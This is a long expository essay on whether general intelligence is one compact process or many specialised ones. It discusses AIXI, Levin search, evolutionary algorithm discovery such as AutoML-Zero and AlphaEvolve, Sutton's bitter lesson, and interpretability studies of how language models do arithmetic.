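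The weights have the same effect as removing a row from the table of two places. Some problems count for more, so some agents can do better than others. Wolpert objects that such attempts to refute the no free lunch theorem merely assume a particular distribution of problems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Real data is compressible, which gives some support to preferring simplicity but doesn't show that the weight should halve with each extra bit.

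The measure also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to a description, but that can be enough to change which of two agents ranks higher. In a language with a one-word command for chess, for example, Deep Blue's skill at chess would count for much more. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they had not found an elegant way to remove the dependence on it.

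### AIXI and the cost of considering everything

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. Hutter (2012) defines it in one line in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI starts with every program that could describe its environment, giving more weight to shorter ones, and discards any that conflict with what it has observed. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaging over the remaining programs and planning to the end of its lifetime.

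Suppose AIXI faces a machine with two buttons, and only two programs still fit its experience. The first program is 10 bits long and predicts that button A always gives a reward of 1 and button B gives nothing. The second is 12 bits long and predicts that A gives nothing and B always gives 3. The first program is two bits shorter, so it has four times the weight of the second, or 80 percent of the total. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for pressing A and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for pressing B. Either button would reveal which program is right, so AIXI presses A, which has the higher expected reward. If it gets nothing, it discards the first program and presses B from then on.

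No computer can run the full version of AIXI. To weigh the programs, AIXI would have to find out which ones fit its observations, but some run forever without producing their next output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs.

No shortcut would let a computer carry out AIXI's method of prediction, which eventually learns to predict any sequence of 0s and 1s that a program can generate. If a computer could carry it out, someone could write a program that runs the method, checks which digit the method gives the higher probability of coming next, and outputs the other one. The method would always mispredict this program's sequence, which contradicts its ability to learn any sequence a program can generate. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could keep revising its estimate of the best action and eventually settle on the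 right one, but nobody could tell when it had.

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* also describes a version that a computer could run. It is based on Levin's universal search, which divides computing time among all possible programs. Hutter's version considers only programs of up to *l* bits and gives each one *t* steps, so choosing an action takes about t × 2^l steps. Even with a limit of 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, there are more than 10^30 programs. A computer that checked a trillion programs a second would take about 40 billion years to choose one action.

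More practical approximations consider a much narrower range of possibilities. Hutter reports that one of them learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. Measuring universal intelligence also requires approximation, because no computer can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

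### Is AIXI one process?

Hutter compares AIXI's one-line definition to the equation z → z² + c, which generates endlessly detailed fractals. He sees no reason why ideal rational behaviour should not also have a simple description, from which abilities such as reasoning emerge. The comparison shows that complex behaviour can have a short definition, but *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* does not count AIXI as compact, because AIXI has to weigh every possible program.

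AIXI differs from a typical ensemble because the programs it weighs are models of the environment, and it always uses the same procedure to plan with them. Its planning is so much closer to a single process than its knowledge is. As AIXI gains experience, most of the weight may shift to a few programs that describe its surroundings well. It then resembles a universally adaptable system, except that it finds specialised models by eliminating the others, not by building new ones.

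Legg and Hutter define intelligence by an agent's performance alone, regardless of how many processes it uses or how much computing power it needs. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller. But the compact hypothesis is about efficient processes, so although AIXI shows that perfect generality has a short mathematical definition, this does little to establish whether a version that could run on limited computing power would be compact.

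### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. He said people are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore many sequences of moves.

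Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and replied with his distinction between general and universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the problems it learns from, but said that large AI models, like brains, in theory come close to being able to learn anything computable. He also found it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

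Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues argued in February 2026 that humans are neither universal in Legg and Hutter's sense nor general in Hassabis's. Legg and Hutter themselves had called the human brain "quite specialised", because much of it processes information from the senses. They were unsure whether a human would score much higher on their measure than some learning algorithms.

Taken literally, Hassabis's claim is too strong. The argument that no computer can run AIXI also shows that every computable learner has some computable sequence it will never learn to predict, however much time and data it gets. Such a sequence is unusual, because constructing it requires knowing the learner's method and making each term the opposite of what the learner predicts. A weaker claim, that a system with enough memory could run any program, is also true of an ordinary laptop with unlimited storage. Nobody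 would call that laptop a general intelligence, because the hard part is finding a useful program in a reasonable time.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a brain can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. For example, a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 60 yes-or-no facts must cover 2^60 combinations, or about a billion billion. Most such rules have no pattern, so the only way to store one is to store every answer. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so each would have to hold more than 10,000 answers. But hardly anyone would ever need to learn a rule with no pattern, so the fraction of all possible functions that a brain can represent is a poor guide to how many useful tasks it can learn.

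Neither of their points about chess settles the matter. Computers play chess better than people do, but a general intelligence could be mediocre at many things, as Legg and Hutter's simple learner is. People invented chess, which shows that they can do much more than they evolved to do, but not that they could do equally well in environments very different from the ones they know.

### The argument from finite resources

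Goldfeder and colleagues use the no free lunch theorem to argue that an AI able to do literally anything is not feasible. They also put the argument in terms of energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks should do better at them.

The energy argument is separate from the theorem, although they present it as another way of framing it. Wolpert and Macready ignore energy and computing time, so their result would hold even if both were unlimited. The energy argument could apply even in a world full of patterns that an algorithm could exploit.

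It also assumes that the tasks get equal shares. A system could instead spend half its energy on the most important task, a quarter on the next, an eighth on the third, and so on, leaving some for every task. Legg and Hutter's weights work similarly. Nearly all the weight falls on a finite number of environments, so an agent could ignore the rest with almost no effect on its score. But that finite number could still be far too large for any real system to handle.

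A more serious problem is that different tasks can require some of the same learning. Suppose ten tasks each take 10 units of effort to learn, and 6 of those units go on a skill that all the tasks need, such as reading. Ten specialists would need 100 units in total. One generalist would need 6 units for reading and 4 for the rest of each task, or 46 in total. The same 46 units would be enough to train only four specialists.

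Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. But tasks can also interfere with one another by competing for the same parameters. Experiments on transfer have had mixed results, which suggests that both happen. If tasks share little or interfere a lot, specialists make more sense.

Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of successful specialisation. They doubt that an AI that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would match a protein specialist, unless it developed specialised parts of its own. A system with such parts could do many kinds of task using specialised processes. Their argument is therefore a better case against a single undivided process than against a single system that does many things.

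Researchers could test the argument by giving the same total amount of computation to one model that learns many useful tasks and to a group of models that each learn one. If the single model did better on most tasks, the benefits of sharing would outweigh the harm from interference for that set of tasks. Researchers would also need to look inside the single model, because it could have succeeded by developing specialised parts.

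## Can a broad search find specialised algorithms that nobody designed?

If general intelligence needs many specialised processes, writing each one by hand would take a very long time, but an algorithm search might produce them automatically. Every such search has a space of candidate algorithms, a way to produce new candidates, a test that scores them, and a limit on time or computing power.

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a simple example, in which an AI system searches for sequences of basic processor instructions that put numbers in order. The system builds each candidate one instruction at a time, like moves in a game, up to a limited number of moves. A test runs the candidate on unsorted numbers and rewards correct output and speed. People chose the set of instructions, the building method, the test and the move limit, but they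 didn't write the sorting algorithms the system found.

### The cost of trying every program

The broadest possible search tries every program that a computer can run. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described the universal search that Hutter later adapted for AIXI. It works on problems whose answers are easy to check. For instance, finding two numbers that multiply to give a particular 600-digit number can be very hard, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Some programs never stop, so Levin's search runs them all in turns instead of waiting for each to finish. It gives a program *l* bits long about 2^(−l) of the running time, so each extra bit halves a program's share.

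If a solver needs 1,000 steps, including the time to check its answer, and is 20 bits long, it gets about one in every million steps of the search, so the whole search takes about 10^9 steps. If the solver is 40 bits long, it gets about one step in every trillion, and the search takes about 10^15 steps. A computer that runs a billion steps a second would finish the first search in about one second and the second in about 13 days. It would need more than 36,000 years to find a 60-bit solver, even though 60 bits can store only about seven characters of ordinary text.

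*Searching for Bobby Fisher* shows that, in general, the search takes at most 2^l × (T + V) steps, where l is the solver's length in bits, T is its running time and V is the time to check its answer. Because 2^l doesn't grow with the size of the problem, the search is slower than the best solver only by a fixed factor, and in this theoretical sense it is close to optimal. It also looks like a compact general intelligence, since one short procedure works on any problem with checkable answers. But like AIXI, it gets its generality from an infinite collection of programs, and the fixed factor is far too large for it to find any but the shortest.

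Trevisan (2010) points out that even a cleverer universal search can't reduce this slowdown to a polynomial in the program's length, such as l² or l³, unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists think is false.

A practical search therefore has to focus on likelier candidates, and earlier successes can help identify them. In 2004 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which works through a series of problems and lets new programs use the solutions to earlier ones. Suppose a 40-bit program contains a 20-bit routine that the search has already found. If a 5-bit name can call that routine, the new program needs only 25 bits, and finding it takes about 33,000 times less work. The saving depends on the problems sharing parts and coming in a helpful order.

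### Choosing among specialised algorithms

A search can also save time by considering only algorithms that already work. In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice called choosing among them the algorithm selection problem. He proposed measuring some features of a problem and using them to predict which algorithm would do best. For example, insertion sort, which moves each item back until it is in the right place, is very quick on a list nearly in order but slow on a long shuffled one. A program could check how shuffled a list is before deciding whether to use insertion sort.

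SATzilla, which Lin Xu and colleagues described in 2008, chooses among existing solvers for satisfiability problems, which ask whether some combination of true and false values meets every condition in a list. One solver may take seconds on a problem that takes another hours, but do much worse on the next problem. SATzilla measures features of each problem, such as the ratio of conditions to variables, predicts how long each solver would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. An early version won three gold medals at an international competition in 2007 using solvers that other people had written.

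Good predictions matter more as the number of solvers grows. With two solvers, a computer could run both side by side and take at most twice as long as the better one alone. With 1,000 solvers, each of which takes one second on its own kind of problem, running them all side by side would take 1,000 seconds. A chooser that spent two seconds measuring features and picked the right solver 90 percent of the time would take about 103 seconds on average, even if each wrong choice took 1,000 seconds. If it were right 99 percent of the time, the average would fall to about 13 seconds.

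SATzilla is a single solver that does well on many kinds of satisfiability problem by choosing among a set of specialised solvers. It is like a small version of ensemble general intelligence. It can't solve a problem that none of those solvers can handle, so dealing with new kinds of problem requires a way to make new algorithms.

### Evolving a learning algorithm

One way to find such algorithms is to imitate biological evolution. *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (Hillis, 1988) describes a simulation that evolved programs for sorting numbers. More accurate and efficient programs were more likely to survive, and the survivors produced offspring by combining their code, with occasional random changes. After tens of thousands of generations, the population of hundreds of thousands of programs contained very efficient ones. Hillis wrote the simulation but did not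 understand in detail how these programs worked.

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, used evolution to search for algorithms that learn. They supplied 65 mathematical operations, most of them taught by the end of high school, and a skeleton of three empty functions. One function prepares the computer's memory, one makes predictions, and one changes the memory once the right answer is given. In each cycle, the search took a few algorithms at random from its population, copied the best of them, made a random change to the copy and removed the oldest algorithm. A change could add or delete an instruction, replace a whole function, or alter one of an instruction's values.

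Good algorithms were very rare in this space. Only about one random program in 10 million beat a standard method at fitting a simple linear relationship, and on another easy task as few as one in a trillion did. Evolution was five times as efficient as random sampling on the linear task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder, until random sampling found no good algorithms.

Evolution has this advantage because it can keep partial improvements. If a program needs six particular instructions, and a random guess at each has a one in 100 chance of being right, guessing all six at once takes about a trillion attempts. If each correct instruction raises the score and the search keeps it, finding all six takes only about 600 attempts. But if the score stays at zero until all six are right, evolution does no better than guessing. The search therefore needs a test that rewards partial solutions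 as well as complete ones.

The number of tasks in the test also affected how general the evolved algorithm was. In one experiment, Real and colleagues used a neural network with fixed parameters to generate the right answers for each task. When they scored candidates on a single task, the search produced a specialised program with that network's parameters written into it. When they used 100 tasks with different parameters, writing in one set no longer worked, and the search instead produced a more general program that learned each task's parameters by gradient descent. They had made the search easier by allowing only the operations that such a network needs.

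The next experiment allowed nearly all the operations, and each task was to tell two categories of small images apart. The best evolved algorithm classified 84.1 percent of new images correctly, compared with 82.2 percent for a simple hand-designed neural network and 77.7 percent for a linear method.

In other experiments, Real and colleagues started the search from a working neural network and changed the training conditions. The search rediscovered specialised techniques that human researchers also use. Adding random noise to a network's calculations helps to prevent memorisation, and the search did this in 8 of 30 runs with only 80 training examples, but in none of 30 runs with 800. When training had to be quick, it made the learning steps shrink over time in all 30 runs, compared with 3 of 30 when training could take longer.

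AutoML-Zero was still far from designing modern AI. Its programs had no loops, so it would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. The researchers also had to examine the evolved code by hand to find which numbers needed adjusting for new tasks.

### Letting a language model suggest the changes

Most random changes to a program make it worse or stop it running. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, gets its changes from a large language model instead. The model was trained on a great deal of code written by people, so its suggestions are much more likely to be sensible.

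FunSearch's best-known result concerns a problem that resembles the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three options. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The largest collection without a set has 20 cards. Mathematicians study the same problem with more features. With eight features, there are 6,561 cards, and FunSearch found a collection of 512 without a set. The previous record was 496. FunSearch evolved a short function that gives each card a priority. People had written the rest of the program, which adds cards in order of priority and skips any that would complete a set.

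*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that extends this approach to much larger programs. The user supplies a test and a starting program, which can be very crude, and may add background knowledge. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly picks an earlier program, shows it to a language model along with other good attempts and their scores, and asks for an improvement. It runs the new program through the test and stores the result. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code with only thousands of suggestions from its model, whereas FunSearch typically evolved 10 to 20 lines and needed millions. AlphaEvolve also does better with stronger language models.

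AlphaEvolve found a faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that needs 49 and also works on larger matrices by dividing them into blocks. AlphaEvolve's method can be extended to larger matrices in the same way, but needs 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The researchers had given it a standard program for finding such methods, and it evolved a better one. They also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent.

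For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for answers, rather than the answers themselves. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. Novikov and colleagues report that the final answer often came from a series of specialised programs, with early ones good at making large improvements to a poor answer and later ones good at fine adjustments. People had set up the series of rounds that allowed this specialisation, but nobody had designed the specialised programs or decided how to divide the work among them.

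### A learning rule found by machine

These searches mostly produced methods for particular problems. People can also search for a rule that lets other systems learn, which is closer to the machinery that would build a universally adaptable system. In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how each experience changes the agent, and people normally design that rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a computer search that found an update rule using only toy environments. The rule also worked to some extent on Atari video games.

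A later and much larger project, described in *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), produced a rule called DiscoRL. The rule is a neural network that starts with random parameters, so agents learn nothing useful from it at first. Many agents use it at once, each in its own environment. The researchers use gradient descent to adjust the rule so that the agents perform better, then repeat the process.

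The agents also make some predictions whose meaning the researchers did not specify in advance. During the search, these predictions came to carry information about upcoming events, such as large rewards. The researchers then used a version of the rule discovered on 57 Atari games to train new agents in quite different environments, and it performed well. Versions discovered on more varied environments performed better.

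Learning such a rule takes a lot of experience. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), the search needed about 600 million steps in each Atari game, or 34.2 billion in total. *GREMLIN* follows the same procedure with smaller agents and randomly generated environments, and uses about 225 million steps.

### How much people still supply

None of these searches began from nothing.

| System | Test | Building blocks | Starting point |
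|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Accuracy on small learning tasks | 65 operations and a three-part skeleton | Empty functions |
| FunSearch | A scoring program for each problem | A trained language model and most of the final program | A simple version of one function |
| AlphaEvolve | One or more scores for each problem | Trained language models and optional background knowledge | A complete but often crude program |
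| DiscoRL | Rewards in games and other environments | Neural networks and gradient descent | A rule with random parameters |

Choosing the test can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals and scoring rules, because they discovered some necessary constraints only after seeing early results.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether the evolutionary part of these systems contributes much. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two very simple methods on nine mathematical problems. The first method asked a language model for many separate programs and kept the best. The second also showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully. With a budget of $20 per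 problem, the first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second did so on six.

Expert hints made a bigger difference. On a problem about packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs when its instructions included expert advice, but in only one of three without it. On another problem, where lower scores are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to search a wider range of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

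The comparison has limits. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each of the nine problems. AlphaEvolve also did much better than the simple methods on one problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. It found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while the simple methods reached 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a far larger budget and more expert knowledge, so we cannot tell which advantage explains the gap.

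Newer systems try to improve the search itself. EvoX (2026) changes its search strategy during a run. The method in *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) keeps training the language model on the search results, and it produced better programs than FunSearch's approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems, including EvoX and ShinkaEvolve, to find out where the improvements come from. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's overall structure were more likely to raise its score. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines that the language model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier.

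Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and used a standard tuning method to adjust their numerical settings, with only 24 tests for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the full run. Much of the later progress in these runs was therefore tuning, and the new ideas had come earlier. A high score can also be misleading. On some programming-contest problems, programs that improved on the public test got worse on a hidden one.

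The searches found algorithms that nobody had designed, but only within search spaces that people had carefully prepared. These results are much better evidence that search can produce specialised processes than that it could produce a whole mind, because nobody has a quick automatic test for general intelligence that rewards small steps towards it.

### Evolution as a successful search

In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed that researchers aim to automate nearly all of this preparation. He contrasted this with the usual approach, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and hope to put them together later. An "AI-generating algorithm" would search for better network structures, learning rules, and environments to learn in. AutoML-Zero and DiscoRL mainly address learning rules. Clune thought researchers had paid the least attention to generating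 environments, and people still chose DiscoRL's environments. *GREMLIN*'s random environments are a small step towards automating that choice.

The main reason to think such a search could succeed is that evolution, a similar process, produced the human brain without any knowledge of how brains work. In MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006), the investor Steve Jurvetson calls biological evolution the only "existence proof" that an algorithm can produce something more complex than what came before. Engineers can plan ahead, so with enough computing power they should be able to do at least as well. Jurvetson also warns that an evolved AI might be as hard to understand as the human brain, just as Hillis could not explain his sorting programs.

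Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They estimated the cost of repeating the evolution of nervous systems on a computer by considering about 10^25 neurons, roughly the number in all the animals alive at one time, over a billion years. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations to simulate one second of its activity. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than real time:

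10^25 × 1,000 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second

The estimates ranged from 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second, depending on how detailed the neuron models were. A cluster of a million modern AI chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach only 10^21. Reaching about 10^37, near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, would require 10^16 such clusters.

A search could need much less computation than this estimate, because evolution selected animals for many things besides intelligence, such as resisting disease, surviving cold and attracting mates. A search that rewarded intelligence directly could skip most of this. But the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings, without which the search couldn't test whether a brain is useful.

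Shulman and Bostrom also identified a problem with using our own existence as evidence. Whether intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion, the intelligent beings who wonder about it will find that evolution succeeded on their planet. This is an observer selection effect, because nobody is around to observe the planets where evolution failed. Human evolution therefore shows that such a search can succeed, but not how often it does. If only one attempt in a million succeeds, an engineer should expect to need about a million attempts, which would raise the middle estimate from one year at 10^37 operations per second to a million years at that speed.

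Other intelligent animals provide better evidence. Octopuses and crows can solve some difficult problems, and the ancestors of octopuses separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. Humans could have evolved even if octopuses had stayed simple, so the selection effect does not account for octopus intelligence. This suggests that fairly flexible problem solving is not extraordinarily unlikely to evolve once animals have nervous systems. The evidence is much weaker for the step from there to human intelligence, which happened only once as far as we know.

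### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a subject into their systems. This helps at first, but then a more general method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes it. In chess, for example, programs that relied on massive search beat those that relied more on human knowledge of the game. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries, rather than build in what people have already discovered. He names search and learning as the two methods that benefit most from more computing power.

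If Sutton is right, a search for specialised processes should eventually do better than programmers who write them. But his claim can't hold for every general method. Levin's search is as general as possible, but doubling the computer's speed only lets it find programs one bit longer in the same time. The methods in Sutton's examples improved much faster because they took advantage of patterns in their problems.

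The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that successful systems still relied on human ingenuity. People designed image-recognition networks to treat an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture, so the networks did not have to learn to do this. Training on human-labelled images also relies on human knowledge. The experiments on code evolution support his view, because a better formulation of one problem helped more than the search had.

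Sutton's defenders can reply that this is only a stage, and that later systems will search for formulations and network structures too. In DiscoRL, a search has already taken over a job that experts used to do. The dispute is partly about timing, because human knowledge is most useful when computing power is scarce. Brooks can be right about how to build the best system this year even if Sutton is right about the next 20 years. But Sutton's examples don't show that people will ever be able to stop deciding what the test should reward.

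### Is training a search over algorithms?

Training a neural network fits Sutton's lesson well, and some researchers describe it as a search through possible algorithms. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) treats each setting of a network's parameters as a different algorithm, so gradient descent moves from one algorithm to another as it changes the parameters.

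A network with three parameters, *a*, *b* and *c*, is enough to illustrate the idea. It takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and calculates *m*, which is *x* − *y* if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output is *a*·*x* + *b*·*y* + *c*·*m*.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | What the network calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | The larger number |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | The smaller number |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | The distance between the numbers |
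| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Their average |

For 7 and 4, *m* is 3, so the first row gives 4 + 3 = 7 and the second gives 7 − 3 = 4. If the training examples are varied enough and the right answer is always the larger number, gradient descent will move the parameters towards the first row.

The description is loose in several ways. For example, AutoML-Zero compares separate candidates, while gradient descent keeps adjusting a single one. Gradient descent is practical in large part because working out all the adjustments takes only a few times as much computation as running the network, whereas trial and error would have to test many changes separately.

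There is also no clear boundary between one algorithm and the next. The settings for the average are halfway between those for the larger number and those for the smaller number, and other settings in between give mixtures of the two. Even so, the network's fixed structure rules out many algorithms. For example, no values of *a*, *b* and *c* will make this network multiply *x* by *y*. AutoML-Zero could add a multiplication instruction, but gradient descent can't add operations to the network.

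Training also scores only the network's outputs, so two algorithms that give the same answers on the training examples get the same score. If *x* is larger than *y* in every example, the network can get them all right by calculating the larger number or by repeating *x*. To find out which algorithm the network had learned, someone would have to test it on a pair in which *y* was larger, or look at its parameters.

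## Does a language model contain one general process or many special ones?

It is easy to see what a network with three parameters has learned, but a large language model has billions. Researchers therefore study it much as neuroscientists study a brain, by recording activity and disabling parts to see what goes wrong. Unlike neuroscientists, they can record every unit and change any of them precisely.

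A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or numbers. Most language models are transformers, networks that alternate two types of layer. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other layers, made of simple units called neurons, process the information at each token.

### How researchers trace a computation

Suppose a model completes "86 + 15 =" with 101 and "86 + 16 =" with 102. To test one neuron, a researcher reruns the first problem but gives that neuron the activity it had on the second. If the model's answer shifts towards 102, the neuron matters for this kind of sum.

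Testing every neuron this way would take far too long, so researchers often estimate the effect instead:

estimated effect = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how fast the model's preference for the right answer rises with the neuron's activity. If the activity is 0.8 on the first problem and 0.3 on the second, and the gradient is 2, the estimated effect is (0.8 − 0.3) × 2 = 1. A neuron that is equally active on both problems has an estimated effect of zero, no matter how much the model depends on it.

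Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, through a second network that imitates it. This "replacement model", described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, has 30 million units called features, most of which stay inactive on any given text. The researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it, then graph how the features affect one another and the answer on a single prompt.

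The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model. In the graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

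### Adding 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds the numbers using two paths at the same time.

One path estimates the sum. A feature for adding a number near 57 activates one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which then activates a feature for sums near 92.

The other path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

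When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. They suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do the sums by a separate process.

The table entry for 6 and 9 does one small job, but the model uses it for much more than arithmetic problems. In one citation, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the entry for 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The entry for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation started at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted about 39 minutes.

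The feature can also supply an intermediate result. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for adding 4 and 5 would normally make the model output "9". Other features detect that the sum must still be multiplied, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27.

### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined individual neurons in four openly available language models and found that arithmetic depends on many narrow rules, or heuristics. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range slightly more likely.

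A few such rules can identify an exact answer. Suppose, for 226 − 68, one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts those ending in 8, and a third boosts those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The only answer that all three boost is 158.

Nikankin and colleagues identified a circuit for arithmetic in Llama3-8B. When they replaced the activity of everything outside it with average values, the model kept 96 percent of its performance on their measure. The circuit included most of the neuron layers, but they found that about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of the later layers were enough for each type of arithmetic. They could match 91 percent of those neurons to at least one heuristic.

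Disabling all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and had less effect on other problems. The model could still solve many of the affected problems because it uses several heuristics for each one. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage the researchers examined, so the heuristics had not replaced an earlier method.

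Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor simple memorisation. Their findings resemble those from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also combined a rough estimate with a rule about the last digit. Whether to call this an algorithm depends partly on the definition, since the method taught in schools also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums. The important difference is that the school method works for numbers of any length.

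These models may not use it because of how their input represents numbers. Llama3-8B receives 226 as a single token, not as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. They also defined the types of heuristic themselves, so they could have missed a pattern that people don't find natural.

A part learned for one task can also help with a new one. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers, worked out its method, and copied its parameters into a larger network. They then trained the larger network on a mixture of 80 percent subtraction and 20 percent addition. It became accurate at both and used the inserted addition circuits for both.

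### Mechanisms that work across subjects

The best-known general mechanism in language models is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. Attention layers contain many parts called heads, each of which takes information from selected earlier tokens. An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a story introduces "Marta Quillfeather" and later mentions "Marta", the model can predict "Quillfeather" even if that name never appeared in its training data.

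First, a head in an earlier layer labels each token with the one before it, so "Quillfeather" gets the label "Marta". Then, when "Marta" appears again, the induction head attends to the token with that label and copies it. Olsson's team found induction heads in models of many sizes. They appeared abruptly early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text. The evidence that the heads caused this improvement is strong for small models but mostly correlational for large ones.

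An induction head does a very specific job, but it can do it with names, computer code or random symbols.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses some of the same features in different languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three cases. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the question used. They could also change "small" to "hot", or change the language of the answer, without changing the rest of the computation.

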